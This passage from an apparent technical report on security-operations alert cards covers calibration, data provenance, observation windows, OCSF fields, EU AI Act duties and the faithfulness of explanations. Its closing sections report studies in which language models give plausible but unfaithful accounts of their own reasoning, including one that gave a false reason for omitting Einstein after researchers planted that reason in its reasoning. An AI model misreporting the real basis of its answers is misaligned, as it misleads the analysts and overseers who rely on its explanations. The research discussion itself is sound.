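People learned to correct confidence that was consistently too high or too low, and ended up as accurate as those who saw the standard version. Reversed confidence was much harder, and 44% of that group never became reliably better than chance. The researchers modelled the learning with a familiar formula:

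log odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log odds of displayed confidence

This has the same form as Platt scaling, except that participants adjust *b* and *w* from experience. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.60 and *w* about 0.69, which would turn a displayed 97% into a perceived 95%. A new analyst who read FIN-207's score as a probability would probably correct it only slightly.

SOC analysts have worse conditions for learning to discount an overconfident detector than participants in the experiment did. Participants received immediate feedback on every case, whereas analysts may wait days to hear about an escalated alert and may never hear about a closed one. The confidence shown in the experiment was also unusually informative, since an ideal observer could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly. In a SOC, what analysts learn also becomes obsolete when a new model version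 changes the scores.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a result that seems to favour showing miscalibrated probabilities. In a preregistered experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from a 94% accurate model, and finally worked alone. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the predicted category.

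The first group's calibration error, on a measure where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed. Classification accuracy improved by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. Novices usually give too many extreme answers, and people seem to have learned from the cautious display to give fewer.

This finding applies to training, because the final test took place without the AI. Analysts make live decisions with the card in front of them, and cautious numbers would distort those decisions. Halving the log odds, for instance, would turn a 5% alert into a 19% alert and push it over the 9% threshold. A SOC could use cautious displays in training exercises and keep calibrated ones for live alerts.

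In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. A SOC that wants to use an analyst's confidence as an independent check should therefore record it before showing the card's confidence figure.

Even a calibrated probability may be hard to combine with an analyst's own impression. FIN-207's 40% could be an average of 60% for alerts that look suspicious to an analyst and 20% for those that look harmless. An analyst who already found the alert suspicious and relied on the 40% would then underestimate the risk. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested a related idea with 703 people playing an online card game. The AI's confidence was more useful when it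 agreed better with the players' own confidence, and adjusting it to be calibrated at each level of the players' confidence improved results. Making the same adjustment in a SOC would require analysts to record their confidence on many alerts whose outcomes later became known.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest earlier measurement of miscalibrated displays. Its 126 participants tried to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

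| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | Not applicable |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

An error of ten points in either direction reduced the benefit participants got from the advice by roughly 40%, and most did not notice the error. FIN-207's raw score is wrong by 57 points.

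In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. This time, about three-quarters recognised the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected good advice more often, so their overall results did not improve. A SOC should therefore correct an overconfident score before displaying it, rather than rely on a warning next to it.

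### Do analysts ignore the confidence field?

Participants in these experiments had only one task and good reason to look at the confidence figure. An analyst with hundreds of alerts waiting may read the label and severity but never reach the uncertainty field. The work of calibrating and displaying confidence would then be wasted.

People in more demanding settings seem to notice displayed confidence. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low displayed confidence reduced clinicians' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and slowed their diagnoses. High confidence only slightly increased trust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence levels helped people follow correct advice and rely less on wrong advice. But the effect can be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language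 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not.

None of this evidence comes from a SOC queue. Professional analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial responded strongly to the agent's labels, but even they saw only the agent's overall accuracy, not a probability for each email. The objection could therefore be correct for routine triage.

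Analysts may also have good reasons to ignore the field. If a product marks almost every alert "Med", which in STIX covers 30% to 69%, reading the field rarely changes what they do. The same is true if a detector gives 0.97 to both beaconing malware and update services. Analysts who have learned this would have no reason to read a new, calibrated figure until they saw that it behaves differently.

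The safest design works even if analysts don't read the probability. The SOC can use the probability to order the queue and set the recommended action, and print the number on the same line as the recommendation. An analyst who reads only "Escalate" on FIN-207's card will still make the right decision. However, a wrong cost ratio or an outdated base rate would affect every recommendation at once, and analysts who skip the number would be unlikely to notice.

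## Data sources, observation window and model version

The 40% chance of malware on workstation FIN-207 comes from one version of one detector, which read two kinds of record from a single day. Another data source, a longer period or a newer version could produce a different figure, so a card needs to show where the verdict came from. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, call this provenance and include in it the data sources, the context that other systems added to them, the time window and the model version.

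### What each kind of record can show

The exact contents depend on the product and its settings, but the common kinds of telemetry have typical strengths and blind spots:

| Telemetry | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Network flows | Which addresses communicated, when, and how much data passed | The program responsible, or what the data contained |
| DNS logs | Which names a machine looked up, and the answers | Whether a connection followed, or contact with an address that needed no lookup |
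| Sign-in logs | Which account signed in, when and from where, and whether it succeeded | Who was at the keyboard, or use of a stolen session that needs no new sign-in |
| Email records | Sender, recipient, links, attachments and delivery | Whether an attachment ran on the recipient's computer |
| Endpoint records | Which programs ran, what started them, and which files and connections they opened | Machines without the recording software, or activity that an attacker hid from it |

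For FIN-207, the flow records are enough to count the connections and measure their timing. The DNS logs may supply the name behind the outside address, but the number of lookups may not match the number of connections, because computers keep a DNS answer for a period that the name's owner sets. If that period is an hour, 1,440 connections a day may need only 24 lookups, and a detector using only DNS logs would detect an hourly pattern. If the address is written into the program, there may be no lookups. Neither source identifies the program, so the missing endpoint records are an important gap.

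Even the name "FIN-207" probably depends on another source. Flow records normally contain network addresses, which many organisations reassign from one device to another. *Understand rule detection delays*, in Google Cloud's SIEM manual, gives an example in which an event arrives at 1:00 pm with only an address. The log that links the address to a workstation arrives at 2:30 pm, and the system then adds the workstation's name to the earlier event. If that link is wrong, the analyst investigates the wrong machine. The card should therefore list the address log as a source, even though the detector never used it to judge the connections.

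### Four reasons for finding nothing

An empty search result can arise in four ways, and they call for different responses.

| State | Example for FIN-207 | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing found | Endpoint records cover the whole day and contain no suspicious program | Count it as evidence against malware |
| Not collected | FIN-207 has no endpoint recording software | Get the evidence another way, such as by examining the machine |
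| Collected but late | The software recorded the day, but the records have not reached the SOC | Wait, or fetch them directly |
| Outside the detector's design | The SOC has email records, but this detector does not read them | Search them separately |

Whether a check found nothing or never ran can change an analyst's decision. Suppose there is a 40% chance that malware caused an alert, and an endpoint check would find 90% of malware that behaves this way and never flags harmless software. If the check ran and found nothing, the chance of malware falls to about 6%, below the threshold for escalation, and the analyst can close the alert. If the check never ran, the chance is still 40%. A card that showed "Endpoint: no findings" in both cases would lead the analyst to close alerts that should go to an investigator.

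Language models can make the same mistake. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, four models judged a vague alert, "Suspicious behaviour", during a real attack on a test web server. In one version, they received only the alert and a summary of network warnings, and could not search the logs. None of the 400 runs reached the correct verdict, "malicious". Two models nearly always answered "uncertain", which was reasonable given how little information they had. But Gemma 3 called the attack benign in all 100 of its runs, and Qwen3 did so in 35 of 100. When the models could search the logs and summarise the results, those figures fell to 4 and 3. Without searching, Gemma also answered "benign" every time for a period with no attack, so its verdict could not distinguish an attack from normal activity.

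Software can separate most of these states. To distinguish "nothing found" from "not collected", it can count all the records that a source sent about the machine, including harmless ones. Thousands of ordinary endpoint records with no suspicious program among them suggest a real check. If the machine was switched on but the source sent no records about it, there is probably a gap in the data. Logs can also arrive late, so Google's system waits at least an hour before it evaluates any rule that depends on the absence of an event.

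A count can still miss selective gaps. Chowdhury and Tanvir note that an attacker could mislead analysts by tampering with logs or suppressing chosen events, since analysts may assume that an absence of events means nothing is wrong. A gap can itself be a warning. If FIN-207 had endpoint software that stopped reporting a minute before the first connection, the analyst should become more suspicious, but a card that showed only "not available" would hide this timing.

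Some checks are also incomplete. The searches in the web-server experiment returned at most five rows each, to keep the models' input short. A search with that limit can find an attack that generates hundreds of failed sign-ins, but it could miss a single malicious event. A card for such an agent should distinguish a full search from a sample.

### How late records disappear

A short ingestion delay can cause a scheduled rule to miss events. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and examines events from the previous five. If an event takes two minutes to reach the SIEM, it may arrive after one run and be more than five minutes old by the next, in which case the rule never examines it.

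Suppose FIN-207 makes a connection at 30 seconds past each minute. In every five-minute period, the first three connections arrive in time and the last two do not. Over a day, the rule would find 864 of the 1,440 connections, in groups of three with a three-minute gap between groups. A detector that looks for evenly spaced connections might then miss the pattern, even though FIN-207 connected every minute.

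Microsoft handles the delay by looking back seven minutes but accepting only events that arrived in the last five, so that no event is counted twice. This covers delays of up to two minutes. If a laptop spent an hour offline and then uploaded its records, those from early in that hour would still fall outside the seven-minute period.

Google's system reruns many rules to catch events that arrive late. In one of its examples, a rule needs two events from 9:03 and 9:05 am, but the 9:03 event does not arrive until 10:05. The first run finds nothing, and a second run about four hours later produces the alert at around 2:00 pm. Google Cloud's *Understand rule replays and MTTD* explains that a SOC can add a final run about 30 hours after the first. For rules that combine several events, any event that arrives after the last run is never counted for the period that run checked. This applies even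 to a rule that covers 48 hours of activity, so the rule would miss an event that arrives 36 hours late. Simple rules about single events have no such limit.

If the SOC used such a rule for beaconing, a laptop that was off the network for a weekend could upload two days of suspicious connections on Monday without triggering an alert. The records would be searchable in the SIEM, so an analyst could easily assume that the detector had examined them.

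### The observation window

The observation window is the period whose records the detector used. The card needs to state the window's start and end, the time zone and the time of scoring. A phrase like "last 24 hours" is not enough, because its meaning changes as the alert waits in the queue.

The scoring time is separate from the end of the window because records keep arriving in between. Google Cloud's *Timestamp definitions* distinguishes the time an event occurred, the time a local system collected it and the time the SIEM received it. For alerts, it also distinguishes the period an alert covers from the time the system created the alert. A replay can create an alert many hours after the period it covers. An analyst who mistook the creation time for the time of the activity would search the wrong part of the day.

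Time-zone errors can look like missing data. Google's system treats a timestamp as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) if the log doesn't specify a time zone. An event at 10:00 am in New York in winter (15:00 UTC) then appears to have happened at 10:00 UTC and arrived five hours late. If FIN-207's flow records had the correct time but its DNS logs had this error, each lookup would seem to come five hours before its connection, and a detector might not match them. Clock changes also affect windows set in local time. When the clocks change, the window from 9:00 am to 9:00 am the next day lasts 23 or 25 hours, which gives 1,380 or 1,500 contacts instead of 1,440.

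The length of the window determines which patterns a detector can find at all:

| Contact interval | Contacts in 10 minutes | Contacts in 24 hours | Contacts in 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 10 | 1,440 | 10,080 |
| 1 hour | 0 or 1 | 24 | 168 |
| 12 hours | 0 or 1 | 2 | 14 |

A beaconing detector looks for contacts repeated at a regular interval, and *n* contacts have only *n* − 1 intervals between them. Contact every 60 seconds gives nine intervals in ten minutes, which is enough to suggest a rhythm, though many short-lived programs behave the same way for that long. Contact every 12 hours gives about two contacts in a day, and the single interval between them cannot show repetition. The detector needs six days to collect 11 or 12 intervals. A result of "no beaconing found in 24 hours" is therefore almost no evidence against such malware, and an analyst cannot know that unless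 the card shows the window.

A longer window can also obscure recent activity. If malware began contacting its server every minute an hour ago, a 24-hour window contains 60 contacts and 23 quiet hours. A detector that relied on the average would calculate 2.5 contacts an hour and might miss them. Longer windows can also delay the alert. Google's system runs rules with windows longer than 48 hours at intervals of one-tenth of the window, so a rule with a ten-day window runs once a day. A SOC can use short and long windows together, but each card should state the window used for its verdict.

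Some detectors join several time windows into one alert. KAIROS, the detector used in *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025), reads a computer's audit logs in fixed 15-minute windows. It marks a window as abnormal when enough surprising events occur in it, then links abnormal windows that involve the same programs or files. The attack in the *PROVEX* test lasted from 11:00 to about 12:15 and covered five windows. A card that showed only the window with the highest score would make a 75-minute attack look like a 15-minute one. The card should show the whole span and note that the detector scored each window separately.

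The window can also extend past the alert. In the web-server experiment, the models received logs from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it. The later records may show what an intruder did next, but a card shown at the moment of the alert could not have been based on them.

### Why a "benign" verdict expires

A "benign" verdict is based on the records that had arrived by the time of scoring. It can become wrong without any new activity on the machine, because late events may complete a pattern, or a threat-intelligence service may add FIN-207's outside address to its list of attackers' servers the next day. Google's system re-evaluates old events when context changes, such as when a database changes an address's location from the United States to Canada, and can raise an alert that the first evaluation did not.

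According to Google Cloud, updating a data table, such as a SOC's own list of suspicious addresses, does not cause single-event rules that use the table to re-evaluate past events. An analyst who closed FIN-207's alert because its address was not on the list would not be notified when someone added that address.

A card can date its verdict, as in "No attack found in records received by 09:07 UTC on 4 November". The software should also allow corrections to closed alerts and rescore them when data from a missing source arrives or the reputation of an address changes. It makes sense to rescore only the alerts whose probability the new records could move across the threshold, because rescoring every closed alert after every new record would take a lot of computation and mostly confirm the old results. The alerts to rescore include any that an analyst closed while a relevant source was late.

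A verdict of "malicious" can become outdated for the same reasons. A change ticket that arrives an hour late may show that the IT department installed monitoring software on FIN-207 that morning. The card should then show both verdicts and their times, because a colleague may already have disconnected the machine because of the earlier one.

### What "model version" has to identify

The name of a model is only part of what determines a verdict. A complete version also covers the written rules and reference lists around the model, the threshold for action and the calibrator, the function that converts a raw score into a probability. A language-model agent adds the prompt, the tools it can use and limits such as the number of rows per search. Changing any of these can change the result for FIN-207 while the evidence stays the same:

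| Change | Score | Chance of malware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 40% | Escalate (threshold 9%) |
| New model gives the same records a lower score | 0.80 | 8% | Close |
| Calibrator now assumes a live base rate of 5% | 0.97 | 63% | Escalate |
| SOC raises the threshold to 50% to shorten the queue | 0.97 | 40% | Close |
| Someone adds the outside address to a list of approved servers | None | None | No alert |

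The second row assumes that the developers calibrated the new model's scores on the same half-malicious test data. The model is unchanged in the last three rows, so a card that gave only the model's name would look the same before and after. If the developers replaced the model but kept the old calibrator, the card would show a precise probability that nobody had checked.

The web-server experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter for an agent. All four models had the same prompts, search tools and logs, and each judged every set of logs 100 times.

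| Model | Attack logs: "malicious" | Harmless logs: "benign" | Harmless logs: "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |

In this experiment, a SOC that replaced Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-5-mini would catch slightly more attacks, but every harmless alert would go to an analyst as "uncertain". An analyst who had learned that "uncertain" was a rare and worrying answer would have to relearn what it means. The experiment used one attack, an invented alert and small models that are now old, so the percentages do not apply to current products. But a SOC should expect an agent's verdicts to change when its underlying model changes, and should test for that before switching.

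Given the same prompt and the same harmless logs, Gemma returned "benign" about half the time and "uncertain" the other half. Recording the complete version number is therefore not enough to reproduce what the analyst saw, so the SOC has to save the actual output.

The card has room for only a short identifier, such as "Beacon detector 4.2.1, configuration 118". It should link to an audit record, a stored account of the verdict for anyone who reviews it later. That record should hold:

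- the exact version of every component
- the input records, or a lasting reference to them
- the raw score, the displayed probability and the recommendation
- for an agent, the searches it ran, what they returned and its full answer
- the analyst's decision and its time.

The audit record should preserve the input values as they were at the time of scoring, because a reference to the input records may not be enough. Google's system can add names and other context to stored events after receiving them (its documentation gives limits of 24 hours and seven days for different rules), so a later search may return details that the detector never had.

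### Drift and the date of last validation

A version number records changes to the detector but not changes in its environment, which can matter just as much. Drift can ruin calibration, as Santillana's tests on later days of traffic showed, even when every component keeps the same version.

Chowdhury and Tanvir give examples of ordinary changes that alter what a score means, such as new software, new sign-in policies and a move to remote work. In one scenario, a detector flags suspicious commands on many computers just after a legitimate software installation. The shared timing, signed installer and change ticket all suggest a harmless cause, but the detector's accuracy was measured before any of them existed.

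The date of last validation helps an analyst judge whether a card's confidence figure still applies. Suppose the SOC last checked the beaconing detector in September, and in October the finance department installed telephone software that contacts a server every minute. An analyst who knows about the installation can tell from the date that the 40% does not account for the new software and is probably too high for FIN-207.

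The date of the last validation can mislead on its own. A check from last week is of little use if the network changed yesterday, and a year-old check may still hold for a stable factory network. The card should also state what data the check used, such as "300 live alerts", because a recent test on laboratory data that is half malicious is weak evidence of how the detector performs in live use. The validation date must also apply to the detector version shown on the card. If that version was released after the last validation, nobody has validated it, and the software can detect this by comparing the release and validation dates.

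Chowdhury and Tanvir recommend monitoring the detector's inputs, the number of alerts and how often analysts overrule it. A sudden change in any of them could prompt an early check. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test these measures. The signals are also ambiguous, since a jump in alerts may come from drift, a broken log source or an attack.

With some invented details, FIN-207's card could now have these entries:

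| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources used | Firewall flow records and DNS logs, both complete; address log for the workstation's name |
| Not collected | Endpoint records |
| Not read by this detector | Sign-in logs, email records |
| Observation window | 3 November 2026, 09:00 UTC, to 4 November 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Scored | 4 November 2026, 09:07 UTC |
| Version | Beacon detector 4.2.1, configuration 118 |
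| Last validated | 14 September 2026, on 300 live alerts |

### Which fields exist in OCSF

An alert often passes through several products before an analyst opens it, and each may drop details it has no field for. OCSF, the common alert format whose confidence and verdict fields came up earlier, has fields for only some of these items.

| Card item | Place in OCSF | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used | `data_sources` | Which sources were missing, late or incomplete |
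| Observation window | `start_time`, `end_time`, `timezone_offset` | The period the detector searched |
| Time of scoring | `created_time`, when the finding was created | A separate time for the score itself |
| Detector version | `analytic`, with a name, identifier, version and algorithm | Threshold, calibrator, prompt and tools |
| Language model | `ai_model`, with a provider, name, identifier and version | A standard place in an alert |
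| Last validation | None | Date and test data |

The start and end time fields are the easiest to misread. According to Query's *Detection Finding*, a vendor's copy of the format's definition, they record the times of the first and last events in the alert. If malware contacted its server at 03:00 and 15:00, the fields would show a 12-hour span even if the detector had searched a whole week. Anyone who took them for the observation window would think the detector had searched only those 12 hours.

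The source field in Query's *Finding Information* is a plain list of names. A product can write "firewall" and "DNS" there, but it has no standard way to record in the list that endpoint records were absent. The verdict "Insufficient data" applies to the whole case and does not identify which data is missing. According to Tenzir, individual events can carry more detail, including separate times for when something happened and when the logging system recorded it, and a flag for records that were cut short. Software could compare the two times to work out which sources were late, provided it still had the events.

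Support for language models is recent. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added the `ai_model` object. In a development copy of version 1.9.0, lmodel's *AiOperationProfile* attaches this object to records of program calls, data access and running processes, but not to alerts. The format can therefore record which model an agent used, but the alert containing the agent's verdict has no standard field for the model. lmodel's *AiModel* also lists "beta" as an acceptable version, which would not let an auditor identify the model that ran.

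A SOC can store the missing items as tags, which are name-value pairs that OCSF allows on an alert. Its own software can then read them, but another company's product probably won't be able to interpret "calibrator_version". A wider standard may take time. AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to ratify OCSF by June 2026, but a Russian submission that the ITU (2026) posted in late August still called it a draft and raised "critical issues" with it.

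### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging, information and human oversight that resemble parts of a card and its audit record. They apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- **Article 12, logging:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace its operation and identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
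- **Article 13, information for users:** the provider must make the system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known limits and the human oversight it needs.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article specifically mentions automation bias.

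None of these articles requires a card for each verdict. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with a good manual, which is closer to a model card than to a card for a single alert. But an analyst can hardly interpret a particular output without knowing which data were missing that day, so a card would be a practical way to support Articles 13 and 14.

Most SOC detectors are probably outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) does not count components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" as safety components. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude them. By contrast,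 the Commission counts an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, because it directly protects people and equipment.

The recital does not exempt every security tool. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, and this one concerns only critical infrastructure. The word "solely" narrows it further, since a waterworks system that detects both intruders and dangerous pressure also has a safety purpose. Another high-risk category covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could fall into it, depending on how the employer uses the scores.

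Security functions built into products may be classified as high-risk under product-safety law. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission treats some AI security components in wireless devices this way. FIN-207's detector is separate software that reads a company's logs to find attacks, so it should not be high-risk under either product-safety law or the infrastructure category.

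The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for critical infrastructure and employment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

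## The reason given for a verdict, and whether it is the real one

FIN-207's card can now name the records, the day and the detector version behind the alert, but the analyst still cannot tell what in those records produced a score of 0.97. Software can give a reason in several forms:

| Form | Example for FIN-207 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 1,440 connections to one outside address in 24 hours, 60 seconds apart | Does not show how much the detector relied on it |
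| Feature attribution | Regular timing added 0.56 to the score, and a rare destination added 0.36 | Depends on what the software compares the alert with |
| Counterfactual | With random timing, the score would have been 0.20 | Describes the detector, not the threat |
| Graph of linked events | FIN-207 → name lookup → outside address | Omits anything the detector has no records of |
| Text by a language model | "The workstation is probably infected, as it regularly contacts a rare address" | Can sound well founded when it is not |

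The graph is short because the detector had no endpoint records. With those records, it might have linked a downloaded file to the program it installed, and that program to the outside address. A card should label the missing step "program unknown", because a direct line from the workstation to the address looks like a complete explanation.

### Shapley values with two features

Feature attribution divides a detector's score among its input features. A common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payout among players according to their contributions. In SHAP, the features are the players and the score is the payout. To estimate the score without a feature, the software replaces that feature's value with values from a reference set of other cases, as Eriksson and Grov explain in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022).

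Suppose the detector uses only two features, regular timing and a destination that few other machines contact, and the reference set is ordinary office traffic:

| FIN-207's own values used for | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.05 |
| Timing only | 0.45 |
| Destination only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.97 |

If the software adds timing first, the score rises by 0.40, from 0.05 to 0.45. If it adds timing after the destination, the score rises by 0.72, from 0.25 to 0.97. The Shapley value of timing is the average of the two, 0.56. The destination adds 0.20 or 0.52, which gives 0.36. Together the values make up 0.92, the difference between FIN-207's score and the reference average. With more features, the method averages over every possible order:

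value of feature *i* = average over all orders of (score with *i* and the features before it − score with only the features before it)

Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

These values are easy to misread. If many machines turn out to contact the destination, the score falls to 0.45, the table's value for timing alone. An analyst might subtract 0.36 and expect 0.61, but each feature raises the score more when the other is present.

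The ranking also depends on the reference set. Suppose the software used the half-malicious test data instead, where regular timing is common, and the four averages were 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.97. Timing would then get 0.16 and the destination 0.31, so the ranking would reverse for the same detector and alert.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such choices matter. Replacing values one at a time can create impossible traffic, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP settings, so the study compared ordinary explanation methods with versions adjusted to respect protocol rules. Across 66 pairs of configurations on each of four datasets, the average correlation between feature rankings was only 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some pairs also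 involved different detectors, which could legitimately rely on different features. But even on the same neural network, SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to small variations of a case. A card that shows feature weights should therefore record the explanation method, its reference set and the detector version.

Even a stable attribution describes only the detector. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions and cannot prove malicious intent.

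### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual states a change that would have altered the verdict. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gives the example of an alert that would drop in priority if its source address were not on a threat list. For FIN-207, random timing would have lowered the score to 0.20. After the correction for the live base rate, that is a 0.5% chance of malware, and the card would have recommended closing the alert. (The 0.25 in the Shapley table is an average over many timings, while a counterfactual makes one specific change.)

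This tells the analyst that the verdict depends on timing, but not that malware with random timing would be harmless.

The software should obtain a counterfactual by rerunning the detector on altered records that describe something that could happen. A counterfactual can only change inputs that the detector reads. "If approved monitoring software made these connections, they would be harmless" is useful advice, but the detector has no endpoint records, so its score would still be 0.97. The card should present that sentence as something for the analyst to check.

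### Faithful reasons and plausible reasons

A reason is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the verdict, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and argues that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case when someone acts on it. Suppose FIN-207's detector in fact relied on timing, and also learned to associate one firewall with attacks because most of the malicious training examples came from it:

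| Reason on the card | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| "The connections are exactly 60 seconds apart" | Yes | Yes |
| "Firewall 3 recorded the connections" | Yes | No |
| "The address is on a list of attackers' servers" (the detector reads no such list) | No | Yes |

The odd reason about the firewall is valuable because it exposes a fault in the detector. Eriksson and Grov showed SOC staff a real explanation with a similar oddity. One of the three most influential features for a network scan was a packet's "time to live", a counter that limits how far the packet can travel, which had a value of 254. That value has little to do with scanning and may reflect how the dataset's creators generated their attacks. Replacing it with a more sensible reason would make the card more convincing but hide a possible fault.

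Evaluators can also confuse whether an explanation matches expert knowledge with whether it reflects what the detector used. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes missed security-critical features that a logic-based method found. Its test of correctness is whether the features match known attack mechanics. But if a detector ignores a feature that experts consider critical, a faithful explanation should leave that feature out.

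An explanation can also accurately report the detector's reason for a verdict when the verdict is wrong. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that their software correctly explained some false alarms, in which the detector had reacted to rare but harmless maintenance. An analyst could use such an explanation to spot the mistake, or could take it as confirmation that the verdict was right.

### How to test faithfulness

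Nobody can directly observe a complex model's reasons, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

One approach removes the evidence that an explanation calls important. Dhanuka and Rastogi's PROVEX explains alerts from the detector KAIROS by highlighting links in a graph of events, such as a web server starting a command shell. They used two measures:

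- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the detector's probability after removing the highlighted links. It was 0.82, and higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall when only the highlighted links remain. It was 0.15, and lower is better.

Removing the link from the web server to the shell cut the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert, while removing two links rated unimportant changed the score by 1% and 3%. This is good evidence that the explanation matches what the detector used, but it comes from one attack on one computer. Removing links can also leave a record of activity that would never occur, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that a detector's response to impossible input can distort these tests just as it distorts attributions.

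*NLLog* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary logs. It rewrites each log record as a sentence and scores the sentence's influence, so an analyst can trace a reason back to a record. On one log collection, removing the most influential sentences lowered the model's estimated probability of an anomaly by an average of 0.55 in cases it had correctly flagged. No one has yet run the equivalent tests on AIT-ADS, a collection of security alerts.

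Researchers can edit a language model's input and see whether the answer changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a model that misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it, and when they changed the names to "a" and "b", it misread the program only once in 30 attempts. Even with such experiments, the researchers expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete. They also gave a second model three tools for reading the first model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which edits would matter.

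*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests a model's explanation of its own decision by adding a detail to the input. If the detail changes the decision, the explanation should mention it. A SOC could apply this test by adding the words "high confidence" to the name of FIN-207's alert. If the agent's verdict changed from "uncertain" to "malicious" but its explanation mentioned only the timing, the explanation would have left out something that affected the verdict.

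### How fluent text can hide a weak verdict

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system for finding bank accounts that move stolen money. Its analysts found SHAP charts slow to interpret and preferred short narratives written by a language model. This preference is reasonable, since "a sudden spike in inflows" is much clearer than a variable name followed by "+0.34". The paper also cites a study in which over 90% of non-experts found such narratives convincing. That figure measures plausibility, and a narrative about a mistaken score could be just as convincing.

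*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers. The explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. The same effect in a SOC would be most harmful for a weak verdict, because the analyst would see less reason to open the records.

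How much a written explanation can reveal about the verdict depends on the language model's role. When the model describes another detector's attributions, people can check the description against them. *ExAI5G* (2026) tested whether descriptions gave the correct direction of each feature's influence, and three models scored from 0.91 to 0.99 on 20 cases. Even a perfect score would not show that the attributions were faithful to the detector.

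A language-model agent that explains its own verdict is harder to check. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the internal processes behind their answers, that asking for an explanation may change the answer, and that models can produce coherent but misleading accounts. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a model named Einstein in about 99% of its ordinary answers about the 20th century. Researchers then inserted into its reasoning a reason to leave him out. When asked about the omission, the model said he had done most of his work before that century.

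A model's written reasoning steps may not reveal much either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning texts for opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as those for matching answers, although GPT-4o's did change noticeably. Texts about the same question naturally share many words, so the measure could miss a small but decisive difference.

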